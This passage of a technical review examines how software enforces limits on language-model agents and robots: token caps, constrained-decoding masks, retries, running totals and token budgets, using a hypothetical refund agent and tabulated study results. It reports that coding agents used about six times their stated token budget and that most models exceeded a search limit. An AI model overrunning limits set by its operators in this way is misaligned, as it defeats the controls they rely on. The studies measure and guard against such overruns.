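Software can enforce a token budget without a mask, by stopping the model when it reaches the limit. In Nabi and colleagues' experiment, coding agents used on average six times the budget stated in their prompt. A hard cap would have kept every agent within its budget, but a cap cuts the answer off instead of making the model write a shorter one.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how such a cap affects answers. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,319 school maths problems with greedy decoding under caps between 8 and 1,024 tokens, and only the cap changed between runs.

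| Cap in tokens | Answers cut off | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100.0% | 0.1% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

All of these runs stayed within their caps. With a cap of 256 tokens, 59 percent of the answers were incomplete, and most of those had no final result. The model did not adjust the length of its answers to the cap, and the program cut off whatever didn't fit.

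Reasoning makes this worse, because the answer comes last. When Verma turned on reasoning and kept the cap at 256 tokens, the model used all 256 before it began its answer. Still, 8.4 percent of the replies counted as correct, presumably because the scoring program found the right number in the unfinished reasoning. In the Taboo experiment, GPT-OSS had 2,048 tokens for reasoning, and on 1 to 2 percent of the cards it used them all before it wrote a description.

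A mask affects which tokens the model chooses. If it limits the refund agent to amounts up to 50 dollars, the decoder guides the agent to a complete, permitted amount. A cap instead leaves every token before the limit unchanged and then ends the text. A tool call cut off halfway is harmless because the harness can't execute it, but half a calculation is useless to the user.

A decoder can also steer text towards an ending, as Dang, Song and colleagues' method does for tool calls by blocking tokens that would leave too little room to finish. For a reasoning model, the harness could end the reasoning at the budget and give the model a separate token allowance for its answer. The answer would then be complete, though it might be wrong if the model had not finished its calculation.

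### How much a mask can add

If the decoding engine applies the whole rule and the output is complete, constrained decoding gives 100 percent compliance. The gain over a prompt alone then equals the prompt's violation rate, so constrained decoding helps more when prompts are less reliable.

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it keeps to a stated limit. Without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B broke the Taboo ban more than three times as often as Gemma, which has a fifth of its parameters. Maninger and colleagues likewise found only a weak relation between size and success. Reasoning mattered more in the Taboo game, reducing GPT-OSS's violations from 24.7 to 1.5 percent. This was nearly as large a reduction as the fixed mask achieved, but the model could use up to 2,048 tokens per card instead of 80. A mask may therefore take less computation to enforce a ban on words.

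How much constrained decoding helps depends on the kind of limit, because limits differ in how often prompts fail and in whether a decoder can fix the failure. Models usually follow simple bans and short lists of options anyway, so a mask adds a little reliability with little downside. They miss exact lengths and totals more often, but decoders are less useful there because they can't make the model plan a text that fits. Masks help most with unfamiliar formats, where prompts often fail and the decoder can enforce the format.

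A small improvement per action can be worthwhile for the refund agent, because rare violations add up over its 40 daily actions. The same improvement would hardly matter for a newsletter that must stay under 200 words.

### Checking and retrying

The usual alternative to a mask is to state the limit in the prompt, check the finished output and ask again if it breaks the limit. Of the experiments above, only TreeCoder's includes this method. Princis and colleagues tried two versions with CodeLlama 7B. The first generated new programs until one passed the checks, and the second also added the failed attempts to the prompt. TreeCoder was faster than both and solved more tasks.

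TreeCoder was faster partly because it checked syntax and comments while the model was still writing, so it could abandon bad programs early. But it also generated several programs at once, while the retry methods generated them one at a time. Retries could run in parallel too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the advantage of checking during decoding. The comparison also used CodeLlama, a small model from 2023, and stronger models need fewer retries.

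The best evidence on stronger models comes from *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, which combined a schema in the prompt with retries. After retries, 25 of the 973 runs still failed, 24 of them by Claude Haiku 4.5. Constrained decoding could therefore have prevented at most one failure among the other eight models, though it would also have avoided some retries. None of these runs used constrained decoding, so the results don't show which method gives better answers.

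Retrying with an error message lets the model reconsider the whole action, which a mask does not. If the model tries to refund 90 dollars when the maximum is 50, a mask may turn the refund into one of 9 dollars. A harness that rejects the call and states the maximum lets the model offer 50 dollars or escalate the complaint. The harness still needs a rule for when the retries run out, such as passing the case to a colleague.

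None of these experiments takes a strong current model and compares a good prompt plus a check and a retry with the same prompt plus a mask. One obstacle is access. Maninger and colleagues, for example, could not apply their mask to GPT-4o because OpenAI doesn't let customers control the choice of each token. Providers' own schema features now make such a comparison possible for the rules those features support. It would need to count failed attempts, extra tokens and wrong answers as well as final compliance.

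## Experiments on what enforcement does to correctness

An output can stay within its limit and still be wrong, and researchers have argued since 2024 about whether enforcement makes wrong answers more common. That year, Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a format such as JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter restrictions reduce accuracy more. dottxt replied that the comparison was unfair because the free and restricted conditions used different prompts.

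dottxt sells decoding software and had a stake in the outcome, but its objection was reasonable. A developer who moves from free text to an enforced schema usually changes the prompt, the form of the answer, the tokens the decoder may choose and the program that reads the result. Any of these can lower the score. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a later causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that other differences may have caused some of the earlier losses.

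### Separating the prompt from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on competition maths, graduate science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that requested one of four formats, and then with the same prompt and a mask that enforced the format. Across the six open models, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average and the mask lowered it by another 1.6.

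The table shows the results for maths answers in JSON, without extended reasoning. The last two columns give the change from free text in percentage points.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
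| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.2% | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.9% | −0.5 | +2.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.8% | +1.1 | +3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78.3% | +2.1 | +4.7 |

The average loss was 1.6 points, but on these problems the mask lowered the scores of four of the six open models by 3.5 to 10.9 points, beyond what they had already lost from the request. The four commercial models all did slightly better with enforcement than in free text. But when GPT-5.4 nano had to answer the same problems in XML, it lost 2.7 points from the request alone and 59.4 with enforcement. Good results with JSON therefore don't guarantee good results with another format, even from the same provider.

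These scores measure reasoning regardless of format. Lee and colleagues counted a reply as correct if it contained the right answer, even if it was not valid JSON. A harness that reads only JSON would have rejected such a reply, so the scores overstate how well the prompt-only condition would do in many real systems.

### Three types of constraint

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) count such replies as failures and reach a more favourable view of masks. They also distinguish three types of constraint.

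| Type | In their experiments | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Format constraint | The reply is a JSON object, and the answer field may hold any text | The tool call has a field for the action and one for the amount |
| Validity constraint | The answer is a non-negative whole number, or exactly four letters | The amount is a whole number from 1 to 50 |
| Reasoning constraint | The reasoning begins with "Let's think step by step" | The reasoning begins with the delivery date |

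They argue that a mask on the answer can't make a correct answer less likely. This follows from the masking formula given earlier, under which the probability of a permitted output can only rise or stay the same. The argument assumes that the prompt and the reasoning before the answer don't change, and that the mask permits the correct answer in the form the test accepts.

The same formula limits how much a mask can change. If C is the feasible mass and the output always finishes, the permitted outputs together gain the probability that the forbidden ones lose. This is 1 − C, the rate at which the unmasked model breaks the rule. With the same prompt, a mask can therefore raise or lower the share of correct answers by at most 1 − C. For example, if the unmasked model breaks the rule 3 percent of the time, a mask can change accuracy by at most 3 percentage points.

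"No harm" here means no harm compared with a single unmasked attempt. In the earlier example, the refund agent writes 20 dollars 18 percent of the time with or without the mask, so the mask does no harm if 20 is the correct amount. But a harness that discards forbidden amounts and tries again would arrive at 20 in 64.3 percent of cases.

The mask can also block the correct answer. For example, Maninger and colleagues' rules for web requests and TreeCoder's ban on capital letters blocked some correct programs.

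Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters on maths and on joining the last letters of several names. An eleventh model extracted answers in some of the tests. When the prompt stayed the same, adding a format and a validity constraint together never lowered a model's average accuracy on the school maths and letter tasks.

Some of the gains reflect easier parsing more than better reasoning. On school maths problems, the mask raised Gemma 2 9B's score from 0 to 86.7 percent, but only 0.2 percent of its unmasked replies were in the required format. Two common faults across models were putting code fences around the JSON and explanations before it. Nguyen and colleagues concede that failing such replies may seem harsh, but the prompt hadn't allowed either. A developer could recover many of them with a more tolerant parser.

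Validity constraints can improve correctness. When models reasoned in free text and put only the final answer in JSON, Llama 3 8B scored 53.6 percent on the letter task with only the format enforced, and 71.0 percent when the answer also had to contain exactly four letters. In one example, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". The constraint didn't allow the answer to end after three letters, and the model completed it as "oyaa".

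This mask helped because it contained a fact about the correct answer, which always has as many letters as there are names. A refund cap doesn't contain such a fact, because it reflects only what the shop permits, and the customer may be owed more than that.

Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" had mixed effects. It raised Qwen3 1.7B's score on school maths from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on competition problems from 62.2 to 55.6 percent, though scores on the competition test varied by several points between runs.

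### Valid but wrong

In other experiments, enforcement lowered accuracy, sometimes by a lot. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared free text with enforced JSON on eleven older open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On a reading test whose answers are phrases from a passage, all six models trained to follow instructions scored 2.4 to 11.3 points lower with JSON. Two of the five base models, which lack this training, scored higher. Llama 3's base model rose from 42.5 to 59.6 percent, while OLMo's fell from 72.0 to 38.0 percent.

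They chose the best prompt separately for each model and decoding method, so the losses reflect changes in prompt and format as well as the mask. The scoring also favours free text, because a reply counts as correct if it contains the right phrase anywhere, and a longer reply has more chances to include it. A limit of 64 tokens reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it.

Another test used the prompt written for free text but switched on the JSON mask. The score of Mistral's instruction-trained model fell from 81.1 percent in free text to 70.9 percent with the mask, and OLMo's fell from 59.4 to 17.4 percent. The no-harm argument doesn't apply here, because the prompt hadn't asked for JSON and the mask blocked the form the models would have used to answer correctly. A developer who enforces a schema should therefore also describe it in the prompt.

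In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on short puzzles and simple sums. The table groups their replies by what a program that accepts only valid JSON would receive.

| Reply | JSON requested in the prompt | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and correct | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid | 38.5% | Almost none |

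The program receives about as many correct answers with the mask as without it. Without the mask, 38.5 percent of replies fail visibly, so the program can ask again or call for help. The mask turns nearly all of those failures into wrong answers that look like any other answer, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from about 20 to 11 percent.

When correct answers inside invalid JSON are counted, enforcing the schema lowered accuracy from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. Accuracy fell most on sums, from 32.2 to 5.3 percent. The schema had room only for the answer, so the models couldn't write out the intermediate step.

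Ray's most striking result comes from a calendar task in which a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn 200 requests into tool calls for booking a meeting. All the calls were valid in both conditions, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 percent with a prompt alone to 48.0 percent with the schema enforced. In one case, the customer wanted a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

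The mask alone can't explain this result if it permitted the same calls that the validator accepted. The unmasked model produced no invalid call in 200 attempts, so 1 − C was probably below 2 percent, far less than the loss of 43.5 points. The prompts may have differed, or the mask may have been stricter than the validator, for example about spacing or the order of the fields. Of the 104 wrong calls, 102 had only the duration wrong, which suggests a specific fault. A developer who checked only validity would have missed the loss.

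Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and found the opposite effect. Over 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt into JSON, enforcement with XGrammar raised average content accuracy for four models and left the fifth at its maximum. Llama 3.2 1B's score rose from 0.771 to 0.986 out of 1. Without enforcement, two of the models wrote prices as text, which the schema didn't allow. XGrammar made them write numbers, and those numbers were correct.

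Some valid outputs were still wrong. One task required a web search followed by an email. The smallest Qwen model called only the search tool, with or without a mask, and the schema accepted a single call. Llama 3.2 1B made both calls under the mask and received full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." There were only 14 hand-made tasks, so each model's average depends heavily on one or two of them. The experiment still shows that some valid but wrong outputs are mistakes the model would have made without the mask.

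### Declining when no tool fits

A list of permitted actions can exclude the correct answer. If an agent is given ten tools and none is suitable, it should decline, but a mask that permits only the ten names prevents this. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) added "None" to the permitted list and tested whether models chose it when no tool was suitable.

The test used 200 user requests. Each appeared once with ten tools that included the right one, and once with ten unsuitable tools, where the correct answer was "None". The prompt told the model to give this answer when no tool applied. Lee ran three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean under three conditions, with identical prompts in each:

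- **Free:** the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- **One line:** the decoder stopped the model at the end of the first line.
- **Mask:** the model also had only one line, and could write only one of the ten names or "None".

Comparing free output with one-line output isolates the effect of cutting the answer short, and comparing one-line output with masked output isolates the effect of the permitted list. A developer who switches on constrained decoding gets both effects at once, because the mask also determines where the output ends.

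| Model and language | Correctly declined: free → one line → mask | Chose the right tool: free → one line → mask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% → 59.0% → 35.5% | 26.0% → 16.5% → 43.0% |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% → 44.0% → 63.5% | 18.5% → 6.0% → 38.5% |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% → 74.5% → 50.5% | 33.8% → 34.0% → 45.0% |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% → 61.5% → 48.5% | 30.9% → 30.5% → 41.0% |
| 4B, English | 57.0% → 57.0% → 48.2% | 12.9% → 66.6% → 72.5% |
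| 4B, Korean | 58.2% → 57.7% → 59.7% | 6.0% → 55.2% → 68.7% |

Compared with free generation, the mask raised the share of correctly chosen tools in all six cases, by 30 percentage points on average. It lowered the share of correct refusals, where the model should pick no tool, by 15 points on average, and four of the six changes were clear losses.

The smallest model's results in Korean show why the middle condition is useful. Cutting the answer to one line lowered correct refusals by 20 points, and the permitted list raised them again by 19.5. A test with only the free and masked conditions would have shown almost no effect.

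Lee also looked at the 698 one-line answers that the mask changed from wrong to a correct refusal. In 545 of them, the unmasked model had given no readable answer, and none of these was a correct refusal that the scoring program had missed. The mask therefore mostly replaced unreadable text with an answer, rather than revealing correct decisions hidden by bad formatting. The other 153 had been readable but wrong, so the mask did sometimes correct a decision.

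These losses don't contradict the no-harm argument, even though the prompts were identical, because the mask blocked some refusals that Lee's scoring program accepted. The program accepted a refusal anywhere in the text if no tool name came before it, but the mask required the answer to start with "None" or a tool name. A model that would have begun a refusal with another word had to start with one of those instead. In the 1.7B and 4B models, refusals were more likely to disappear when the mask removed more of the probability from the possible first tokens. The smallest model showed no clear relation.

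Every condition included the "None" option, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the option helps. Without it, the masked models couldn't have declined at all, so it is clearly worth adding, but the results show that it isn't enough on its own. Lee also used an older prompt style that companies would rarely use with these models. The models gave far fewer unreadable answers with a normal chat prompt, so the percentages may be very different in a real system.

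A schema can also suppress tool calls altogether. Lee describes another 2026 experiment, by Li, Zhang and Lv, in which a mask for JSON replies blocked the bracket that opens a tool call in Qwen's format. Every open model they tested went from always calling the tool to never calling it. Further training didn't help, because the mask acts after the model has computed its probabilities.

### Letting the model reason first

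Most proposed remedies enforce the format only on the answer and leave the reasoning unconstrained. CRANE (Banerjee et al., 2025) adds grammar rules that permit reasoning before the restricted part. *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper by Nguyen and colleagues, lets the model write freely until it produces its end token. The decoder then switches on the mask, and the model writes the answer in JSON, which takes fewer than 15 additional tokens.

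Another remedy is to have the model write a full draft, then convert it to the required format in a separate step. Nguyen and colleagues compared both approaches with a JSON object that had a reasoning field before the answer field. The table gives accuracy on the four-name letter task, with format and validity constraints enforced in every column.

| Model | Reasoning inside JSON | Free reasoning, then mask | Separate draft, then mask |
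|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0.2% | 63.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 65.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.7% | 59.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 69.1% | 75.5% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 87.3% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Free reasoning helped most models, and the gains were very large for three of them. One reason may be that the reasoning field encouraged short explanations. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 73 tokens inside JSON and 157 with free reasoning. However, Qwen3 8B did slightly better inside JSON.

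Nguyen and colleagues attribute these gaps to the prompt and format rather than the mask, because the prompts differed between the columns. This distinction matters more to researchers than to developers, who can't use a schema without its format. If a schema puts the model's reasoning inside JSON, Llama 3 8B will fail this task whether the cause is the prompt, the format or the mask.

Drafting separately was about as accurate as free reasoning in one pass, but it needed a second call and nearly twice as many tokens. It also had help from a larger model, Qwen3 32B, which did the formatting. In Reddy and colleagues' method, the model instead solves the task again with the draft in its prompt, which gives it another chance to correct the answer.

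Drafting in plain text first also helps with prose. Qwen3 32B's writing scored 6.8 points lower with a judge model when Lee and colleagues asked for LaTeX, a markup language for documents, than when they asked for plain text. Writing in plain text and then converting it reduced the loss to 0.5 points. When the model instead reasoned at length and then wrote directly in LaTeX, the loss was 8.4 points. Reasoning completes most of a maths problem, but planning an essay is probably a poor substitute for drafting it.

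Schall and de Melo had less success with reasoning inside the schema. When they added a "thinking" field before the answer in their reading test, all eleven models did worse. Phi-3's score fell from 63.2 to 36.8 percent. Finding a phrase in a passage requires little reasoning, so there was little to gain. The test also limited replies to 64 tokens, and if that limit still applied, the explanations would have used much of the space for the answer.

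Ray recommends the same approach under the slogan "reason free, constrain late", but the calendar experiment doesn't test it. The version labelled delayed packaging only converted the prompt-only replies into a standard form, so it contained the same answers and scored the same 91.5 percent.

### The words in the schema

A mask works better when its permitted words are the ones the model would have used. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews as "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the answer to those two words barely changed accuracy, because the models were already using them. They then kept the prompt but permitted only other words, such as "Good" and "Enjoyable" for positive reviews and "Bad" and "Disappointing" for negative ones. Accuracy fell from 92.6 to 83.4 percent for Qwen3 4B and from 94.6 to 85.8 percent for Qwen3.5 4B.

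The models still interpreted the reviews correctly, but some answers ended up in the wrong group when the decoder blocked the word the prompt told them to use. The refund agent could have the same problem if its prompt tells it to "escalate" a complaint and the schema calls that action "transfer". Using the same word in both places is an easy way to avoid the mismatch.

A field's name can also influence the value the model gives it, because the name is already in the text when the model fills the field in. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* treats field names as a kind of instruction. A model might enter a different amount in a field called "refund_due" than in one called "refund_requested", even if both have the same cap.

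The order of the schema's fields determines what the model can take into account, so an explanation that comes after the answer can't improve it. The schema's other rules matter too. Chavan's schema accepted one tool call for a task that needed two. A minimum of two would have stopped the model from finishing after the search, but it wouldn't have guaranteed a sensible email.

### From output formats to limits on actions

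Most of these experiments compare free text with a structured answer. A refund agent has to write a structured tool call, so any accuracy lost to the format is lost with or without a mask. The shop chooses only whether to request a valid call or enforce one, and with a strong model the difference should usually be small. In Verma's test, for example, 3.5 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the schema. If the prompt stayed the same, a mask that permitted exactly the valid replies could have changed accuracy by at most 3.5 points per attempt.

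The advice to let the model reason first also applies to agents. The shop can let the agent work out in ordinary text what a customer is owed and switch on the mask only for the tool call. This should matter more for the amount, which may take some arithmetic, than for a simple choice of action.

The no-harm argument is much less useful for limits on actions. Any correct answer to a maths problem can be written as JSON, so a well-designed format never rules it out, but a cap on refunds rules out some correct amounts. If the cap is 50 dollars and a customer is owed 90, every permitted amount is wrong and the agent should escalate. A mask is also most likely to change the output in these cases, because the agent will try to write a number above 50. The average effect can therefore be small even when the error rate is high among customers with large claims.

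Lee's experiment is the closest evidence on this problem, because the correct answer there was also to refrain from the usual action. It suggests that including "escalate" in the list may not be enough to make an agent choose it, at least with small models. None of the experiments tested this with a strong current model. The shop could test one by collecting complaints that should be escalated, running the agent on them with and without the mask, and counting how many it escalates in each case.

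## Limits that span many actions, and records of overruns

Suppose the refund agent, which may issue at most three refunds a day, answers four complaints in one day with refunds of 30, 45, 20 and 50 dollars. The fourth refund breaks the limit, but even a perfect mask allows it because each tool call contains a permitted action and a permitted amount.

A stricter schema can't enforce a limit that spans many calls, because a fixed rule doesn't depend on earlier calls. Putting the count in the prompt isn't reliable either, since most models in Wu and colleagues' test exceeded their search limit even when the prompt gave the exact number of searches left.

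### Joining a running total to the mask

The harness can solve the problem by keeping the tally itself and changing the rule before each action. Suppose the shop also sets a daily budget of 120 dollars. Let n be the number of refunds so far today and S their total. Before each complaint, the harness calculates the largest refund it can still allow:

m = min(50, 120 − S) if n is below 3, and m = 0 otherwise

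It then gives the decoder a schema that permits refund amounts from 1 to m, or one without the refund option if m is 0.

| Complaint | Refunds so far (n) | Paid so far (S) | Largest refund (m) | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | $0 | $50 | Refund of $45 |
| Second | 1 | $45 | $50 | Refund of $50 |
| Third | 2 | $95 | $25 | Refund of $25 |
| Fourth | 3 | $120 | None | Escalation |

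The agent can't exceed the budget of 120, because once it has refunded S, the mask permits only refunds of at most 120 − S. This holds before every action, so the guarantee covers the whole day.

The mask also distorts more answers as the money runs out. On the third complaint, for example, a refund of 40 dollars could become 4 dollars, just as 90 became 9 under the cap of 50. The shop should therefore also state the remaining amount in the prompt, and it could remove the refund option once less than, say, 20 dollars is left.

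The harness also has to count correctly when several agents work at once. If two copies of the refund agent both read n = 2, each will issue a refund and count it as the third. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested this failure with agents that shared a budget for model calls. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs when the program checked the total and updated it in separate steps, but in none of 30 runs when the program locked the total during both steps so that only one agent could use it at a time.

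Khan's library, written in Rust, prevents the faulty version from compiling because two agents can't hold the same budget. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well. A shop with one agent therefore needs only a simple counter, but it should still subtract a refund from the budget before sending the payment and add it back if the payment fails.

### Rules about time

Some rules concern the order or timing of actions rather than a total. The shop might want the agent to issue a refund only after the warehouse confirms the return, or to answer every complaint within a day. Robotics researchers have enforced rules like these by masking a robot's actions much as a decoder masks tokens.

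Researchers often use signal temporal logic to write limits that span many actions. It is a formal language for statements about measurements that change over time, such as a robot's position. A basic statement compares a measurement with a number, such as "the distance to the charger is less than half a metre". Longer statements combine these with "and", "or", "not" and expressions for time.

| Expression | Rule for a robot | Rule for the refund agent |
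|---|---|---|
| Always | Stay out of the bedroom for the next 160 steps | Keep today's refunds below 120 dollars in total |
| Eventually | Reach the charger within 150 steps | Answer each complaint within 24 hours |
| Until | Don't dock at the charger until you have checked the stove | Issue no refund until the warehouse confirms the return |

The logic also provides a score for the margin by which a sequence of events satisfies a rule. For an "always" rule, the score is the smallest margin at any time in the period. If the shop's running totals are 45, 95 and 110 dollars, the margins below the 120-dollar limit are 75, 25 and 10, so the score is 10. For an "eventually" rule, the score is the largest margin, because the measurement has to reach its target only once.

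A program can enforce a simple "always" rule by predicting one step ahead and blocking any action that would take the robot into the bedroom. This doesn't work for a deadline, because no single step away from the charger breaks the rule until it is too late to get back. Yüksel and Aksaray (2026), in *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models*, solve this by looking ahead to the end of the period. Their method works with robot models that take an instruction and camera images and assign a probability to each action on a fixed list, such as moving 20 centimetres forward or turning 30 degrees. At each step:

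1. The robot model computes the probability of every action.
2. For each action, a program calculates where the robot would end up. From there it simulates a backup controller, whose only purpose is to satisfy the rule, until the period ends.
3. The program permits the action if the whole path, including the steps the robot has already taken, satisfies the rule.
4. It sets the probability of all other actions to zero, renormalises the rest and draws one.

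In one demonstration, Yüksel and Aksaray placed an alarm clock in the bedroom and another in the bathroom, then told the robot to find one. Without a rule, it went straight to the bedroom. When a rule banned the bedroom and required ten steps at the charger, it charged first, then found the clock in the bathroom.

The main test had three robot models look for a laptop in a simulated house. The rule required them to visit three regions within 180 steps and stay out of two others. Yüksel and Aksaray tried two backup controllers, trained with different methods, and ran each combination 200 times. Every run with enforcement satisfied the rule. The table shows how often the robot also found the laptop.

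| Robot model | No enforcement | Funnel-based backup | TGPO backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100.0% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100.0% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Without enforcement, no run satisfied the rule, but the models had never received it. The test therefore doesn't show how often a robot would follow the rule if it were in the instructions.

The choice of backup controller matters because the program permits an action only if that controller can still satisfy the rule afterwards. A more cautious or less capable controller makes the program block actions that would have been fine. In the terms used for token masks, the method is sound but not complete. Yüksel and Aksaray suggest that the TGPO controller left the robot fewer permitted actions, which would explain the larger losses. SPOC may have had the largest losses because it learned only by imitating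 demonstrations, and the mask pushes it into situations they didn't cover.

The guarantee also assumes that the robot moves exactly as the program predicts. This is reasonable in a simulator that treats the robot as a point on a known floor plan. A real robot slips and bumps into things, and may reach a position from which no action can satisfy the rule. The program then follows the backup controller, and the guarantee no longer holds.

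### Permitted actions that lead to dead ends

A daily cap of three refunds can't by itself leave the refund agent without a permitted action, because the agent can always escalate. It can if the shop also requires same-day refunds for damaged parcels. Suppose the agent issues three refunds for late deliveries, and then a customer reports a broken vase that same day. A fourth refund would break the cap, and anything else would break the new rule. The mistake was issuing the third refund, although that refund broke no rule on its own.

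In *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (October 2026), Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues call a robot's action a safe dead end when it passes the safety check for the next step but leaves no chance of finishing the task safely if the same model stays in control. Another controller might still be able to finish it safely.

Their theory extends the idea of future validity from text to robots. In its simplest form, an action's future validity is the probability that the robot will finish the task safely after taking it. The ideal decoder multiplies the model's probability for each action by this number, so it never chooses an action that makes finishing safely impossible.

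Future validity depends only on the model and the rule when the output is text, but for a robot it also depends on how the world responds, including things the camera doesn't show. Nobody can calculate it exactly while the robot is moving, so Nguyen and colleagues' practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It normally leaves the model's choice alone. When the model is about to repeat an action that failed or caused a collision, or another warning sign appears, a program ranks up to about a dozen alternatives. The ranking combines the model's probability for each action, the safety margin of the next step and a score for future prospects based on recent events.

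They tested the method in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up an object, finding one, and fetching one. Each task used one model with safety training and one without. The comparison method considers only the model's probability and the safety of the next step. Each cell of the table gives the average safety cost per run, a penalty the simulator adds up (lower is better), followed by the share of tasks the robot completed.

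| Task and model | No intervention | Next step only | VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 1.66 / 89.4% | 0.93 / 77.5% | 1.63 / 89.4% |
| Pick up, safety-trained | 0.40 / 92.5% | 0.26 / 85.0% | 0.34 / 93.1% |
| Find | 7.97 / 78.0% | 0.93 / 67.5% | 3.39 / 75.5% |
| Find, safety-trained | 1.12 / 85.0% | 0.26 / 81.5% | 0.86 / 85.0% |
| Fetch | 15.05 / 48.8% | 2.97 / 30.8% | 10.78 / 51.2% |
| Fetch, safety-trained | 3.47 / 57.0% | 1.74 / 36.6% | 3.01 / 55.8% |

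VICS-G lowered the safety cost by 1.9 to 57.5 percent and kept the completion rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original model's. Looking only at the next step lowered the cost much further, but the robot completed fewer tasks, partly because its runs ended sooner. Stopping early also limits the damage a robot can do, much as an agent can stay within a refund limit by escalating every complaint.

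These results are weaker evidence about dead ends than they appear, because VICS-G differs from the comparison method in several ways, including when it intervenes. Nguyen and colleagues also tested VICS-G with only the score for future prospects removed. Including the score lowered the average cost in four of the six settings, but it raised the cost and lowered completion by three points when the model without safety training had to find an object. Most of the benefit may therefore come from not repeating failed actions.

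In a more direct test, the program simulated up to three possible actions, with four continuations each, and chose the action that most often led to completing the task without any safety cost. It did this at most once per run. On the fetching task, the share of runs that finished without safety cost rose from 27.9 percent with VICS-G to 30.2 percent. That is four more runs out of 172, so the difference could easily be chance.

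There is still little research in this area. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on robot manipulation up to April 2026. One of the main gaps it lists in the field is limited evidence for safety measures that act while the model is choosing its action.

The shop can't simulate tomorrow's complaints, but it can avoid a dead end by reserving one refund a day for damaged parcels. If two such parcels arrive on the same day, the rules will still conflict, and a person has to decide which rule to follow.

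### Budgets for tokens

A harness can enforce a refund budget exactly because it has the amount of each refund before it sends the payment. It usually gets a model call's token count only after the call ends. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, build their system for limiting agents around this difference. The harness can count steps, calls to outside services and elapsed time, and refuse the next action when any of these reaches its limit. It can't stop a single call from exceeding the token budget, but it can block later calls.

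If the harness checks before each call that the total is below the budget, the final total can exceed the budget by almost the full size of the last call. In one of Ye and Tan's experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the harness halted it.

Most interfaces let a developer cap the length of each reply, which limits the size of an overrun. The harness can rule out overruns by reserving the most that the next call could use and refusing the call if that amount exceeds the remaining budget. Khan's library works this way, and it never exceeded its cap in 160 test sessions with live models at various temperatures.

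Worst-case estimates leave money unused. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost. A program that reserves five dollars for a one-dollar call will refuse further calls once less than five dollars remains. Counting each request's tokens beforehand makes the estimate nearly exact but adds one to two seconds per call. The method also can't guarantee a spending cap for reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap on the reply doesn't limit.

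Ye and Tan also cover agents that pass work to other agents. The parent agent divides its budget among the other agents, and the harness checks that the shares don't add up to more than the whole. It found no violations across 50 research tasks. However, the check covers only what each agent is allotted, and the agent that used 56,000 tokens was part of this experiment. To keep actual token use within the total, the harness has to halt agents in time or hold back a reserve, for which Ye and Tan suggest 10 to 15 percent.

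The headline result comes from a different experiment, in which two agents wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. The contract set a budget of 50,000 tokens, allowed at most three rounds instead of six, and included messages about the remaining budget. With the contract, the agents used 90 percent fewer tokens on average, 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems instead of 60.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

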